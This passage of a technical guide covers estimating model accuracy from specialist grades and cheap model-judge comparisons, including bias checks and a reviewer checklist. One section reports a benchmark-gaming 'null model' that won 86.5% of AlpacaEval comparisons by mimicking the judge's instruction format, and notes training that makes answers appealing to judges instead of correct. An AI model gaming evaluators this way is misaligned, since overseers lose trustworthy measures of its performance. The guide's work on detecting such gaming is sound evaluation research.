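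*Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best probability of selecting an answer for grading is proportional to the typical size of the prediction's error, up to a maximum of 1. In the pilot table, winning answers are right 86% of the time and losing answers 40%, so the standard deviations of their grades are 0.35 and 0.49. With 100 grades for 1,000 answers, the specialists should grade about 57 winning answers and 43 losing ones, instead of the 65 and 35 expected if every answer were equally likely to be selected. This reduces the variance by only 3%, because the grades of both kinds of answer are fairly uncertain.

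Selection helps much more when a signal identifies answers that are almost certainly right. Suppose half the answers have a 99% chance of being correct and the other half 60%. Grading the uncertain half about five times as often as the other cuts the variance by 30%. According to *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025), three things determine whether the approach works: this kind of unevenness in the cheap rater's errors, the cheap rater's overall error, and how much the expensive ratings vary.

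With unequal selection, a few grades can dominate the estimate. In the last example, each answer in the confident half has about a 3.4% chance of selection, so an error found there counts about 30 times. If a specialist finds one of those answers wrong, the estimate for the pool of 1,000 falls by about three percentage points. If such mistakes are more common than the judge's confidence suggests, the estimate is still unbiased, but its variance can be larger than under equal selection. Setting a minimum selection probability, such as half the average, limits how much any one grade can count.

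Specialists should not pick the answers that look doubtful instead of selecting at random, because nobody would then know each answer's probability of being selected, and the weights could not correct for the choice.

Brawand and colleagues also let the evaluator choose which judges to consult for each case, based on which are worth their cost. In their setting, hospitals monitor a diagnostic AI, with clinicians' chart reviews as the grades and several predictors at different prices as the judges. On synthetic data and three healthcare tasks, at budgets where the choice of predictor mattered, the method's confidence intervals were 10–40% narrower (19–64% lower variance) than those from using a single predictor to choose which cases to grade. At other budgets, it did about as well as the better of the simpler methods.

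### Preference-Calibrated Active Learning

In their paper on annotation budgets, Dong and colleagues jointly choose which cases to grade and which to compare. Their method, Preference-Calibrated Active Learning (PCAL), uses three tiers of data. Every case comes with two free machine guesses at the true label. For a small price, the evaluator can learn which guess is closer to the truth. For a larger price, the evaluator gets the true label, which also shows which guess is closer.

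PCAL works as follows:

1. Use an initial set of fully labelled cases to learn how well the guesses and comparisons predict the truth.
2. For each new case, calculate the probabilities of buying a label, buying only a comparison and buying nothing. Choose the probabilities that minimise the estimate's variance while keeping the expected cost within the budget.
3. Draw each case's tier at random from those probabilities.
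4. Estimate the quantity of interest from the labels, weighting each by the inverse of its selection probability.
5. Adjust the estimate using the comparisons and the free guesses, with coefficients fitted on separate parts of the data.

The adjustment uses an efficient influence function, as in the method for small benchmarks. Its coefficients serve the same purpose as β, so a bad prediction model makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias it in large samples. With enough data, the method performs about as well as, or better than, spending the whole budget on randomly chosen labels.

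PCAL's rule for buying preferences, Corollary 4.6 in the paper, covers the simpler case where the evaluator doesn't select individual cases. For estimating accuracy, let F be the share of the variation in correctness that the free information explains, and G the share that it explains together with the comparison. The evaluator should buy some comparisons if

cost of a grade / cost of a comparison > (1 − F)/(G − F).

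If comparisons explain 23% and there is no free information, a grade must cost more than 4.3 times as much as a comparison for comparisons to be worth buying. If free information already explains 15% and comparisons raise this to 23%, a grade must cost more than 10.6 times as much. For instance, a developer who already has the target model's stated confidence should count only what comparisons add to it.

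The double-sampling rule sets a much stricter threshold of about 15 for the same R² of 23%, because it includes the cost of comparisons on graded questions. In PCAL, those comparisons cost nothing extra, since a label already shows which guess was closer. A specialist's verdict of "correct" doesn't show whether a model judge would have preferred the anchor answer, so the developer has to pay for that comparison too. The threshold of 15 is therefore the right one for the drug-interaction questions.

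Dong and colleagues tested PCAL on simulated data and on a study of politeness. In the simulation, they estimated a coefficient in a linear regression with five variables, using 2,000 cases for planning and 20,000 for the main stage. A label cost 5, 10 or 20 times as much as a comparison. In the politeness study, they used 5,512 requests from Stack Exchange and Wikipedia to estimate how politeness relates to hedging phrases such as "I think". Five people had rated each request, and their average rating was treated as the true score. The guesses came from GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1. They used 1,000 requests for planning and 2,000 for the main stage, and repeated this 100 times. Here a label cost 20, 50, 100 or 200 times as much as a comparison.

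In both tests, PCAL gave shorter 90% confidence intervals than spending the budget on labels alone, with or without the free guesses. The version that selected individual cases gave the shortest intervals, though only by a small margin in the simulation. The intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time, but the politeness study had 100 repetitions, so its percentage has a standard error of three points. The paper shows the interval lengths only in graphs and doesn't report how many labels the method saved.

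We can learn little about real judges from these results because no judge made any of the comparisons. In both tests, the researchers calculated which guess was closer to the known truth, so the comparisons were never wrong. The comparisons were also unusually informative. In the simulation, the two guesses differed by much less than the true values varied, so learning which side of their midpoint the truth was on nearly revealed whether it was above or below its average. For a normally distributed quantity, knowing this alone explains 64% of the variance.

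Assuming error-free comparisons makes even less sense for accuracy, because correctly choosing a right answer over a wrong one is the same as grading them. If cheap comparisons could do this without error, specialist graders would be unnecessary.

PCAL's framework could still work with a judge that makes mistakes, as long as the judge also compares the graded answers. The mistakes would only reduce the saving. But using the grades to fill in the comparisons for graded answers, and the judge's verdicts for the rest, would be a serious error. Suppose the true accuracy is 70%, the judge's win rate is 65%, and the developer grades a tenth of the pool, recording every correct answer as a win and every incorrect one as a loss. The grades and wins would match in the graded subset, so the fitted β would be 1. The adjusted estimate would then average 65.5%, almost the same as the judge's win rate.

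Dong and colleagues used 1,000 or 2,000 labelled cases to plan the purchases, and left them out of both the budget and the final estimate. They acknowledge that discarding these labels loses information and suggest updating the plan as labels arrive. The double-sampling formula is a better choice for a developer who can collect only 100 grades, because it needs only a rough value of R².

### Combining several cheap signals

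A more expensive judge is sometimes the better use of an evaluator's budget. Suppose one judge has an R² of 23% and charges a hundredth of the price of a grade for each comparison, while a second has an R² of 15% and charges a twentieth as much as the first. By the double-sampling formula, the first judge cuts the variance by 14.4% and the second by 13.4%.

*Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) presents MultiPPI, a method for finding the best combination of signals. It estimates how strongly the signals correlate with the grades and with one another, then calculates how many times to collect each signal or group of signals and how much weight to give each. For example, the evaluator can run an expensive judge on a moderate number of answers and use a cheap judge on many more to estimate what the expensive judge's average would have been.

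The experiments tested MultiPPI on three tasks, each with 250 labelled examples and a separate budget for model judges. They therefore show which judges to choose once the examples are labelled, but not how many examples to label. MultiPPI had a lower mean squared error than every simpler method at every budget tested, although the paper gives the size of the gains only in graphs.

One task used comparisons to estimate how often Chatbot Arena users preferred Claude 2.1 to GPT-4 Turbo, with Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges. Among the simpler methods, using Flash alone was best with a small budget, and using both judges was best with a large one. Pro alone was never best, because its verdicts cost more than Flash's and correlated no better with people's votes.

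In another task, closer to measuring accuracy, Cowen-Breen and colleagues estimated the share of error-free solutions in ProcessBench, a collection of solutions to mathematics problems. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, stopped after 125, 250, 375 or 500 words of reasoning. Longer reasoning made its verdicts more accurate, up to about 500 words, but didn't generally make them less biased. With a small budget, MultiPPI relied mainly on verdicts reached after 125 words, because the budget covered so many of them. With a larger budget, it used longer reasoning and corrected the expensive verdicts with cheaper ones.

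The third task was to check facts in AI-written biographies of 524 computer scientists. The judges were panels of one to three copies of a cheap model, which debated for up to two rounds. Adding a copy improved accuracy more than adding a round. The labels treated as correct came from a majority vote of five judgments by Gemini 2.5 Pro, so this experiment measured how well cheap judges predict an expensive one. At large budgets, the 95% intervals contained the target about 94% of the time, but this shortfall disappeared when the number of labels grew with the budget.

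The calculation needs enough grades to estimate all the correlations, and each added judge adds more correlations. With 50–100 grades, the developer would do better to choose one judge using the double-sampling formula, or two judges whose mistakes clearly differ.

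## Finding and preventing systematic bias

The standard error does not show whether an estimate is biased. The adjusted estimate is unbiased only if the developer picks the graded answers at random, treats graded and ungraded questions alike, and gets correct grades. Developers who break these conditions usually have sensible practical reasons, such as saving a specialist's time.

### Grading answers that weren't chosen at random

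Sending specialists only the answers that judges disagree about can bias the accuracy estimate, because the model may be right less often on those answers than on the rest. Suppose two judges disagree on a quarter of the target model's 1,000 answers, and the model is right on 49% of those and 77% of the rest. Its accuracy is 70%, but the estimate will be about 49%, however many of the disputed answers the specialists grade.

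Comparisons correct only part of the bias. If the target model wins 50% of its comparisons on the disputed questions and 65% in the whole pool, the usual adjustment raises the estimate from 49% to 49 + 0.46 × 15, or 56%. This accounts for the lower win rate on disputed questions, but a winning answer is still less likely to be right if the question is disputed.

Skipping answers that are hard to grade usually makes the estimate too high. Suppose a developer draws 100 answers at random, and specialists can't decide whether 20 of them are correct. They mark 61 of the other 80 correct, which is 76%. If only nine of the skipped answers are correct, the share for the whole sample is 70%. Without grades for those 20, the developer knows only that between 61% and 81% of the sample is correct.

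*Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive–Unlabeled Learning* (2026) deals with an extreme case, in which selective human review leaves no answers confirmed as incorrect. Suppose reviewers record only the answers they approve, and they approve 350 out of 1,000. The model's accuracy is 35% if they recorded every correct answer, but 70% if they recorded only half of them.

The developer can check for selection bias by comparing the graded answers with the whole pool on anything recorded for both, such as win rate, length and topic. In a random sample of 100, the win rate has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points, so a gap of 15 points is very unlikely to be chance. A close match does not rule out bias, because specialists may skip answers for reasons that nobody recorded. It is safer to choose the answers to grade with a random number generator before anyone reads them,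 and to send any that the first specialist can't decide on to a second.

When mistakes are rare, it can help to grade some kinds of answer more often, with known probabilities and weights as described earlier. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes a set of job postings in which 13% belonged to the group of interest and a language model missed 55% of those. A random audit of 250 postings would contain only about 18 misses, and the precision of the correction would depend on those few records.

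### Changing the procedure partway through

Suppose the developer runs the comparisons for the 100 graded questions first. The provider then updates the judge, and the new version prefers the target model's answers 10 percentage points less often on the other 900. The pool's win rate drops by nine points, so the estimate drops by 0.46 × 9, or about four points. That is as large as the standard error, even though the target model hasn't changed. Switching to a stricter prompt or a better anchor model at that point would have the same effect.

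If the judge's version changed during data collection, a plot of win rates by date may show a sudden jump. A better test is to rerun about 100 early comparisons and check whether the target model still wins as often. If it doesn't, the developer should rerun the whole pool with one version of the judge.

If the comparisons are run in random order, with graded and ungraded questions mixed together, a change partway through affects both groups about equally. It weakens the correlation between preferences and correctness but adds no bias. If the developer knows when the change happened, and the graded questions in each batch were chosen at random, they can also make separate estimates for the batches before and after the change, then average the two, weighted by batch size.

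### Applying one model's correction to another

After grading one model's answers, the developer may want to reuse the correction for a second model. In the pilot table, the first model was right on 86% of the questions it won and 40% of those it lost. If the second model wins 55% of its comparisons, applying these percentages gives an estimated accuracy of 0.55 × 86% + 0.45 × 40%, or about 65%.

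The second model's true accuracy could easily be 50%. If its correct answers win 80% of the time and its wrong ones 30%, as for the first model, an accuracy of 50% gives a win rate of 55%. The estimate is then 15 points too high, even though the judge treated both models identically. The old percentages of correct answers among wins and losses don't fit the second model because a less accurate model's wins are less often correct. This model is right on only 73% of the questions it wins and 22% of those it loses.

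There is a simple formula for the error. Each point of accuracy changes the win rate by c − e, the gap between the shares of correct and wrong answers that win, and the correction multiplies that change by β. Since β(c − e) equals R²,

transferred estimate = old accuracy + R² × (new accuracy − old accuracy).

With an R² of 23%, the estimate reflects less than a quarter of the difference between the two models' accuracies. A correction transferred from the old model therefore makes every new model look similar in accuracy to the old one.

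In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, for example, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) had GPT-4o-mini predict whether programs would pass their unit tests. They fitted a correction to those predictions using programs by GPT-4o, which passed 87.4% of the time. GPT-4o-mini's own programs passed 80.9% of the time, but the corrected estimate was 6.5 points too high, which is the entire difference between the two models.

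Landesberg and Narayan attribute the error to GPT-4o-mini judging itself, but a simpler explanation follows from the formula. The judge could barely tell working programs from broken ones, approving the two at rates only about five points apart. With such a low R², the corrected estimate would stay near 87% for any model. A deliberately buggy model had a true pass rate 31 points below GPT-4o's, and the corrected estimate for it was 28 points too high. The correction worked for two other versions of GPT-4o, but their pass rates were within 0.2 points of the original's, so guessing 87.4% would have worked too.

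The Rogan–Gladen estimator instead carries over c and e, and would correctly give 50% in the example. Landesberg and Narayan tested this on human preference votes by changing the share of positive labels in the sample used to fit each correction. The true share was about 51%. Their own method's estimate was 14 points too low when the sample had 30% positive labels and 14 points too high when it had 70%, while Rogan–Gladen was off by less than one point in both cases.

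Rogan–Gladen correction fails when the judge's error rates differ between the models being compared but the same rates are used to correct both. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) compares Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, where their true accuracies were 73.8% and 73.5%. The judge, Mistral Large, marked Qwen's answers correct more often, by 4.6 percentage points. Correcting both models with the same error rates widened Qwen's apparent lead to 8.9 points, with an interval of 3.0 to 15.6. PPI++, using separately graded answers from each model, estimated the lead at 0.9 points, with an interval that included zero.

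A judge's error rate may also depend on which models it is comparing. Chen and colleagues measured how often GPT-4o-mini agreed with people who had preferred another model's answer to Claude Opus 4's. It agreed 74% of the time when the other model was Gemini 2.5 Flash and 44% of the time when the other model was Qwen3-235B. Each figure comes from a few dozen votes at most, so chance may explain part of the difference.

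The remedy for all of these problems is to grade a random sample of every model's answers.

### When a cheap outcome can replace the true one

Medical researchers have studied a similar question for decades. A trial may measure a *surrogate endpoint*, such as tumour growth, because measuring survival would take too long. In 1989, Ross Prentice proposed conditions for when a surrogate can safely be used. *Informed decision-making* explains that he wanted a test for a treatment's effect on the surrogate to also be a valid test for its effect on the true outcome.

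*Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* lists four conditions. The treatment must affect the true outcome, it must affect the surrogate, and the true outcome must depend on the surrogate. Finally, the surrogate must fully account for the treatment's effect on the true outcome, so that once we know a patient's surrogate result, also knowing which treatment they received doesn't help us predict the true outcome.

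In model evaluation, the treatment is replacing an old model with a new one, the surrogate is winning a comparison, and the true outcome is being correct. The last condition then requires winning answers to be equally likely to be correct whichever model wrote them. The same must hold for losing answers. The example with 86% and 73% breaks this condition even though the judge is impartial. A judge can meet the conditions for one pair of models and fail them for another, just as a medical marker can be a valid surrogate for one treatment but not for others.

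When the last condition fails, a treatment can improve the surrogate but worsen the true outcome, even though the two are positively correlated. This is called the *surrogate paradox*. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a drug that regulators approved because it reduced irregular heart rhythms, and patients with these rhythms were more likely to die of heart problems. Later trials found that the drug increased cardiac deaths.

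The same thing can happen with a new model:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 60% |
| Correct answers that win | 80% | 85% |
| Wrong answers that win | 30% | 60% |
| Win rate | 65% | 75% |
| Winning answers that are correct | 86% | 68% |
| Losing answers that are correct | 40% | 36% |

For both models, winning answers are more likely to be correct than losing ones. Yet the new model's win rate is ten percentage points higher than the old model's, while its accuracy is ten points lower. Applying the old model's correction to the new model would give an estimated accuracy of 75%.

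Shafie Khorassani and colleagues list three ways the paradox can arise, and each has a plausible equivalent here. First, training might make answers more persuasive while separately making them less accurate. Second, something else might drive both wins and correctness. If a model writes more when it knows a subject well, its long answers will tend to win and to be right, but making it write at length about everything would raise only its win rate. Third, wins and correctness might change on different questions. The model might explain its correct answers better and win more of those comparisons, while making new mistakes on other questions that the judge misses.

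A strong correlation between winning and correctness doesn't rule out the surrogate paradox. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) points out that even Prentice's criterion and several stricter ones allow it.

### Checking a correction on each new model

Landesberg and Narayan propose a weaker condition that an evaluator can test. The evaluator grades a sample of the new model's answers and, from each grade, subtracts the correctness that the old correction predicts. If these differences average zero over the whole population, the transferred estimate is unbiased, even if Prentice's conditions don't hold. Landesberg and Narayan recommend checking this with about 50–200 grades per model.

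Their main test used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4.1 nano scored the responses cheaply, and GPT-5's scores were treated as the truth. They fitted the correction on responses from Llama 3.3 70B and applied it to four other configurations. Three passed the check. The fourth, which was instructed to confuse and mislead users, failed because the correction overestimated its quality by 31 points out of 100.

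This check catches large biases but usually misses moderate ones. With the pilot table's R² of 23% and 100 grades, the average difference has a standard error of four points. The check would therefore miss a five-point bias about three times in four. The developer would need around 500 grades to catch it 80% of the time.

The same grades are more useful for correcting the estimate than for testing it. Adding the average difference to the transferred estimate adjusts it using the new model's own grades, and the result is unbiased even if the old correction is badly wrong. Landesberg and Narayan prefer to withhold the estimate when a model fails the check, partly because the adjustment fixes only the average. That seems too cautious when the developer wants to know the average.

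A corrected estimate can be accurate overall but wrong for subgroups. If a correction overestimates accuracy by 5 points on common drugs and underestimates it by 15 on rare ones, the errors cancel in a pool with three common drugs for every rare one. In an evenly split pool, the estimate would be 5 points too low. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) found a similar problem in models that label online conversations. Agreement with human labels didn't show where the errors fell, and correcting for the overall error rates didn't remove the bias. The paper recommends using the model to help choose which comments people label, but basing the result on the human labels.

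Sood adapts Landesberg and Narayan's method to estimate how often a trusted judge would prefer one model's answer to another's. The adapted method converts the difference z between the cheap judge's scores for the two answers to a probability of winning, 1/(1 + e^(−kz)), and averages the probabilities over all the questions. The trusted judge's verdicts on a small sample determine k. In Sood's data k was 4.26, so a lead of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 means a 60% chance of winning.

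This formula always gives each of two tied answers a 50% chance of winning. That makes the two models' win rates add up to 100%, but it also prevents the formula from correcting for a judge that favours one model. If two models are equally good and the cheap judge adds 0.1 to every score for one of them, that model's estimated win rate will be 60% instead of 50%. The developer would need trusted verdicts on this pair of models to find the error.

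Sood also provides little evidence about closely matched models. Of the 26 untied pairs of answers to the same prompt, 18 involved the deliberately misleading configuration. The cheap judge agreed with GPT-5 on only four of the other eight.

### Correcting judges towards human preferences

Several methods use human comparisons to correct a model judge's bias. They work well if the goal is to predict what people prefer, but they can't remove errors that people and the judge share.

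*Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues, 2024) combines a large set of comparisons by a model judge with a smaller set where people have compared the same answers. It uses plain prediction-powered inference, with human preferences in place of grades.

The method reports a range of possible ranks for each model. For instance, if one of five models is clearly worse than one other and clearly better than two, its rank is 2 or 3. With enough data, the ranges simultaneously contain every model's rank in the human ranking at least as often as the evaluator specifies, such as 95% of the time, however biased the judge is. The method does require some human comparisons for every model.

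ANCHOR, a method from September 2026, drops that requirement for new models. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges*, give each model a human-preference score θ and assume that judge m prefers model i to model j with log-odds

cₘ(θᵢ − θⱼ) + hₘ.

Here cₘ is the judge's sensitivity to differences in human preference, and hₘ is its bias, which depends on measured features of the two responses. ANCHOR estimates cₘ and hₘ using older models that people have compared, then uses these estimates to infer a new model's score from the judges' verdicts alone.

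The method therefore transfers its correction to new models, which assumes that the judge's sensitivity and bias stay the same and that the measured features capture all of the bias. If an unmeasured feature of a new model adds 0.3 to the log-odds that a judge with a sensitivity of 1 prefers it, the model's score will be 0.3 too high. ANCHOR would then predict that people prefer it to an equally good model 57% of the time.

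Judge comparisons can't fully replace human ones. Doubling every human-preference score and halving every judge's sensitivity would leave the judges' verdicts unchanged, so only human comparisons can determine the scale of the scores. In a simulation with 1,000 human comparisons, increasing the number of judge comparisons from 1,000 to 16,000 hardly changed the part of the variance that came from the human data.

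Zhou and colleagues tested ANCHOR on Chatbot Arena by treating each of 20 models in turn as new. On average, it placed a model 0.55 positions from its rank in the human data, compared with 0.85 for a version of Prediction-Powered Ranking adapted to the task. However, ANCHOR's 95% intervals contained the human-based score for only 14 of the 20 models, partly because the intervals leave out the uncertainty in the human-based scores.

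Both methods treat human preference as the right answer. In the earlier ranking example, a mild preference for model B's style gave B more wins than the more accurate model A. If people share that preference, even a perfect correction will rank B above A, and more data will make that ranking more certain. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with human votes on Chatbot Arena 68.34% of the time, but that figure doesn't show which side was right when they disagreed. To estimate accuracy, the developer needs specialists' grades in place of the human votes.

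### Models trained to win comparisons

Training a model to win a judge's comparisons can make those comparisons a worse measure of its accuracy, because making answers more appealing to the judge could be an easier way to win than making more of them correct. By the earlier formula for win rates, if the judge picks the correct answer in 85% of discriminative pairs, each extra percentage point of accuracy raises the win rate by 0.35 points. If 58% of pairs are not discriminative, winning an extra 10 percentage points of those pairs raises the overall win rate by 5.8 points, about as much as a 17-point gain in accuracy.

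In an extreme case, a model can win without answering the question. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues built a "null model" that gave the same irrelevant reply to every prompt. The reply imitated the format of the judge's instructions, which confused the judge about what it was comparing. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the null model had a win rate of 86.5%, even after the benchmark's correction for length.

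That trick is easy to spot by reading a few replies, but ordinary training can produce subtler versions. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Akter and colleagues (2026) detect gaming with invariance stress tests, which check whether a verdict changes when it shouldn't. For example, a developer could reword answers without changing their content. If the new model loses far more comparisons after rewording than the old one does, its wins probably depended on style.

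Choosing among versions causes a milder form of the same problem, even with an honest judge and correct grades. Suppose the developer tests 20 equally accurate versions and reports the one with the highest estimated accuracy. If the errors are independent and each estimate has a standard error of 4.1 points, the reported estimate will be almost eight points too high on average.

In both cases, the developer should collect new grades after training and selection are finished. Evaluating with a judge that was not used in training also helps. The comparisons may save less grading than before, because training can weaken their correlation with correctness.

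### Intervals that are too narrow

An unbiased estimate can still mislead if its confidence interval is too narrow. In the earlier example with 100 grades and 1,000 comparisons, treating the estimated accuracies of winning and losing answers as exact gives a standard error of 0.7 points. The real standard error is 4.1 points, so a 95% interval based on the smaller figure would contain the true accuracy only about a quarter of the time.

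Landesberg and Narayan found the same problem in their Chatbot Arena data. Intervals that treated the fitted correction as exact contained the true value 15–52% of the time, depending on the number of prompts and labels. Refitting the correction with parts of the labelled data left out raised this to 70–89%. Coverage reached 93–99% when they resampled the data 2,000 times, refitted the correction each time and added the average remaining error in the labelled answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* also builds intervals that include uncertainty from both the labelled and unlabelled answers.

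Using many signals makes the problem worse. With normally distributed data and a very large pool, fitting p signals to n grades multiplies the variance by (n − 2)/(n − p − 2), so the adjustment helps only if R² exceeds p/(n − 2), which is 42% for 20 signals and 50 grades.

The developer may not notice that useless signals make the estimate less precise, because the fit looks better with every added signal. If the target model is right 70% of the time and all 20 signals are useless, the true standard error rises from 6.5 points to 8.5. But the fit will capture noise in the 50 grades, so a standard error calculated from the leftover errors will be only about 4.9. Cross-fitting gives a more accurate standard error. With so few grades, choosing one or two signals in advance is better.

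### When the grades are wrong

All of these remedies depend on grades from specialists, who also make mistakes. If they accept 15% of wrong answers and reject 2% of correct ones, a model that is right 70% of the time will appear to be right about 73% of the time (0.70 × 98% + 0.30 × 15%). The adjusted estimate has the same bias, and more comparisons won't reduce it. If specialists see the judge's verdicts and defer to them, R² will rise and the comparisons will look more useful than they are.

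A second specialist can regrade some of the answers without seeing the first verdict or the comparison results. This finds careless mistakes, but not ones that both specialists would make. The developer can test for those by adding answers with known errors, written to look like the target model's, and counting how many the specialists accept. If the developer also adds answers known to be correct, it can estimate both error rates and adjust for them. For example, if the specialists accept 15% of the known wrong answers, 98% of the known correct ones and 73.1% of the target model's, the model's estimated accuracy is (73.1% − 15%)/(98% − 15%) = 70%.

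*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) describes a method that combines several imperfect labels when nobody can provide fully trusted grades. The labels may be biased and differ in accuracy, but the method assumes that their errors are independent given the true label and the recorded information about the case.

Model judges can badly violate the assumption that their errors are independent. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 14 models checked the outputs of other models. All 14 missed the same 26% of the invalid outputs, and all 14 caught another 2%. Independent errors couldn't produce both results, because checkers that erred often enough to all miss 26% of the invalid outputs would almost never all catch one. Unless recorded features such as difficulty explain the shared misses, adding more judges of the same kind won't make up for missing grades.

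### A checklist for reviewing an accuracy figure

Medical researchers have a reporting checklist for trials that rely on surrogate endpoints, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*. Someone reviewing a reported accuracy figure could ask these questions:

1. **What does the figure measure?** A win rate, a rank or agreement with human votes is not an accuracy. Check what counted as correct and when the evaluators decided it.
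2. **Which questions does it cover?** An interval for a fixed pool can be much narrower than one for all questions of that kind.
3. **How did the evaluators choose the answers to grade?** Ask how many they drew, graded and skipped. If they skipped any, recalculate the figure with all of those counted as wrong, then as right.
4. **How many grades belong to this model?** If there are none, the figure comes from another model's correction and probably sits too close to that model's accuracy.
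5. **How reliable are the grades?** Look for blind regrading and tests with known errors. If a model supplied the "true" labels, the figure measures agreement with that model.
6. **Did anything change during the run?** The judge, prompt, anchor answers and code that reads the verdicts should be the same for graded and ungraded questions.
7. **What is the estimate from grades alone?** With a well-chosen β, the adjustment should typically be about √(SE₁² − SE₂²), where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors before and after adjusting. If they are 4.6 and 4.1 points, that is about two points, so a shift of six needs an explanation.
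8. **Is the interval believable?** Comparisons can't halve its width unless R² is at least 75%. Ask whether the calculation includes the uncertainty in the fitted correction.
9. **How many judges, prompts and signals did the evaluators try?** If they picked the best using the same grades that produced the estimate, ask for a check on new ones.
10. **Did the developer train or select the model using this judge?** If so, rely only on grades collected afterwards.
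11. **Do the results hold for important subgroups?** Look for enough grades in each one, especially where mistakes would do the most harm.
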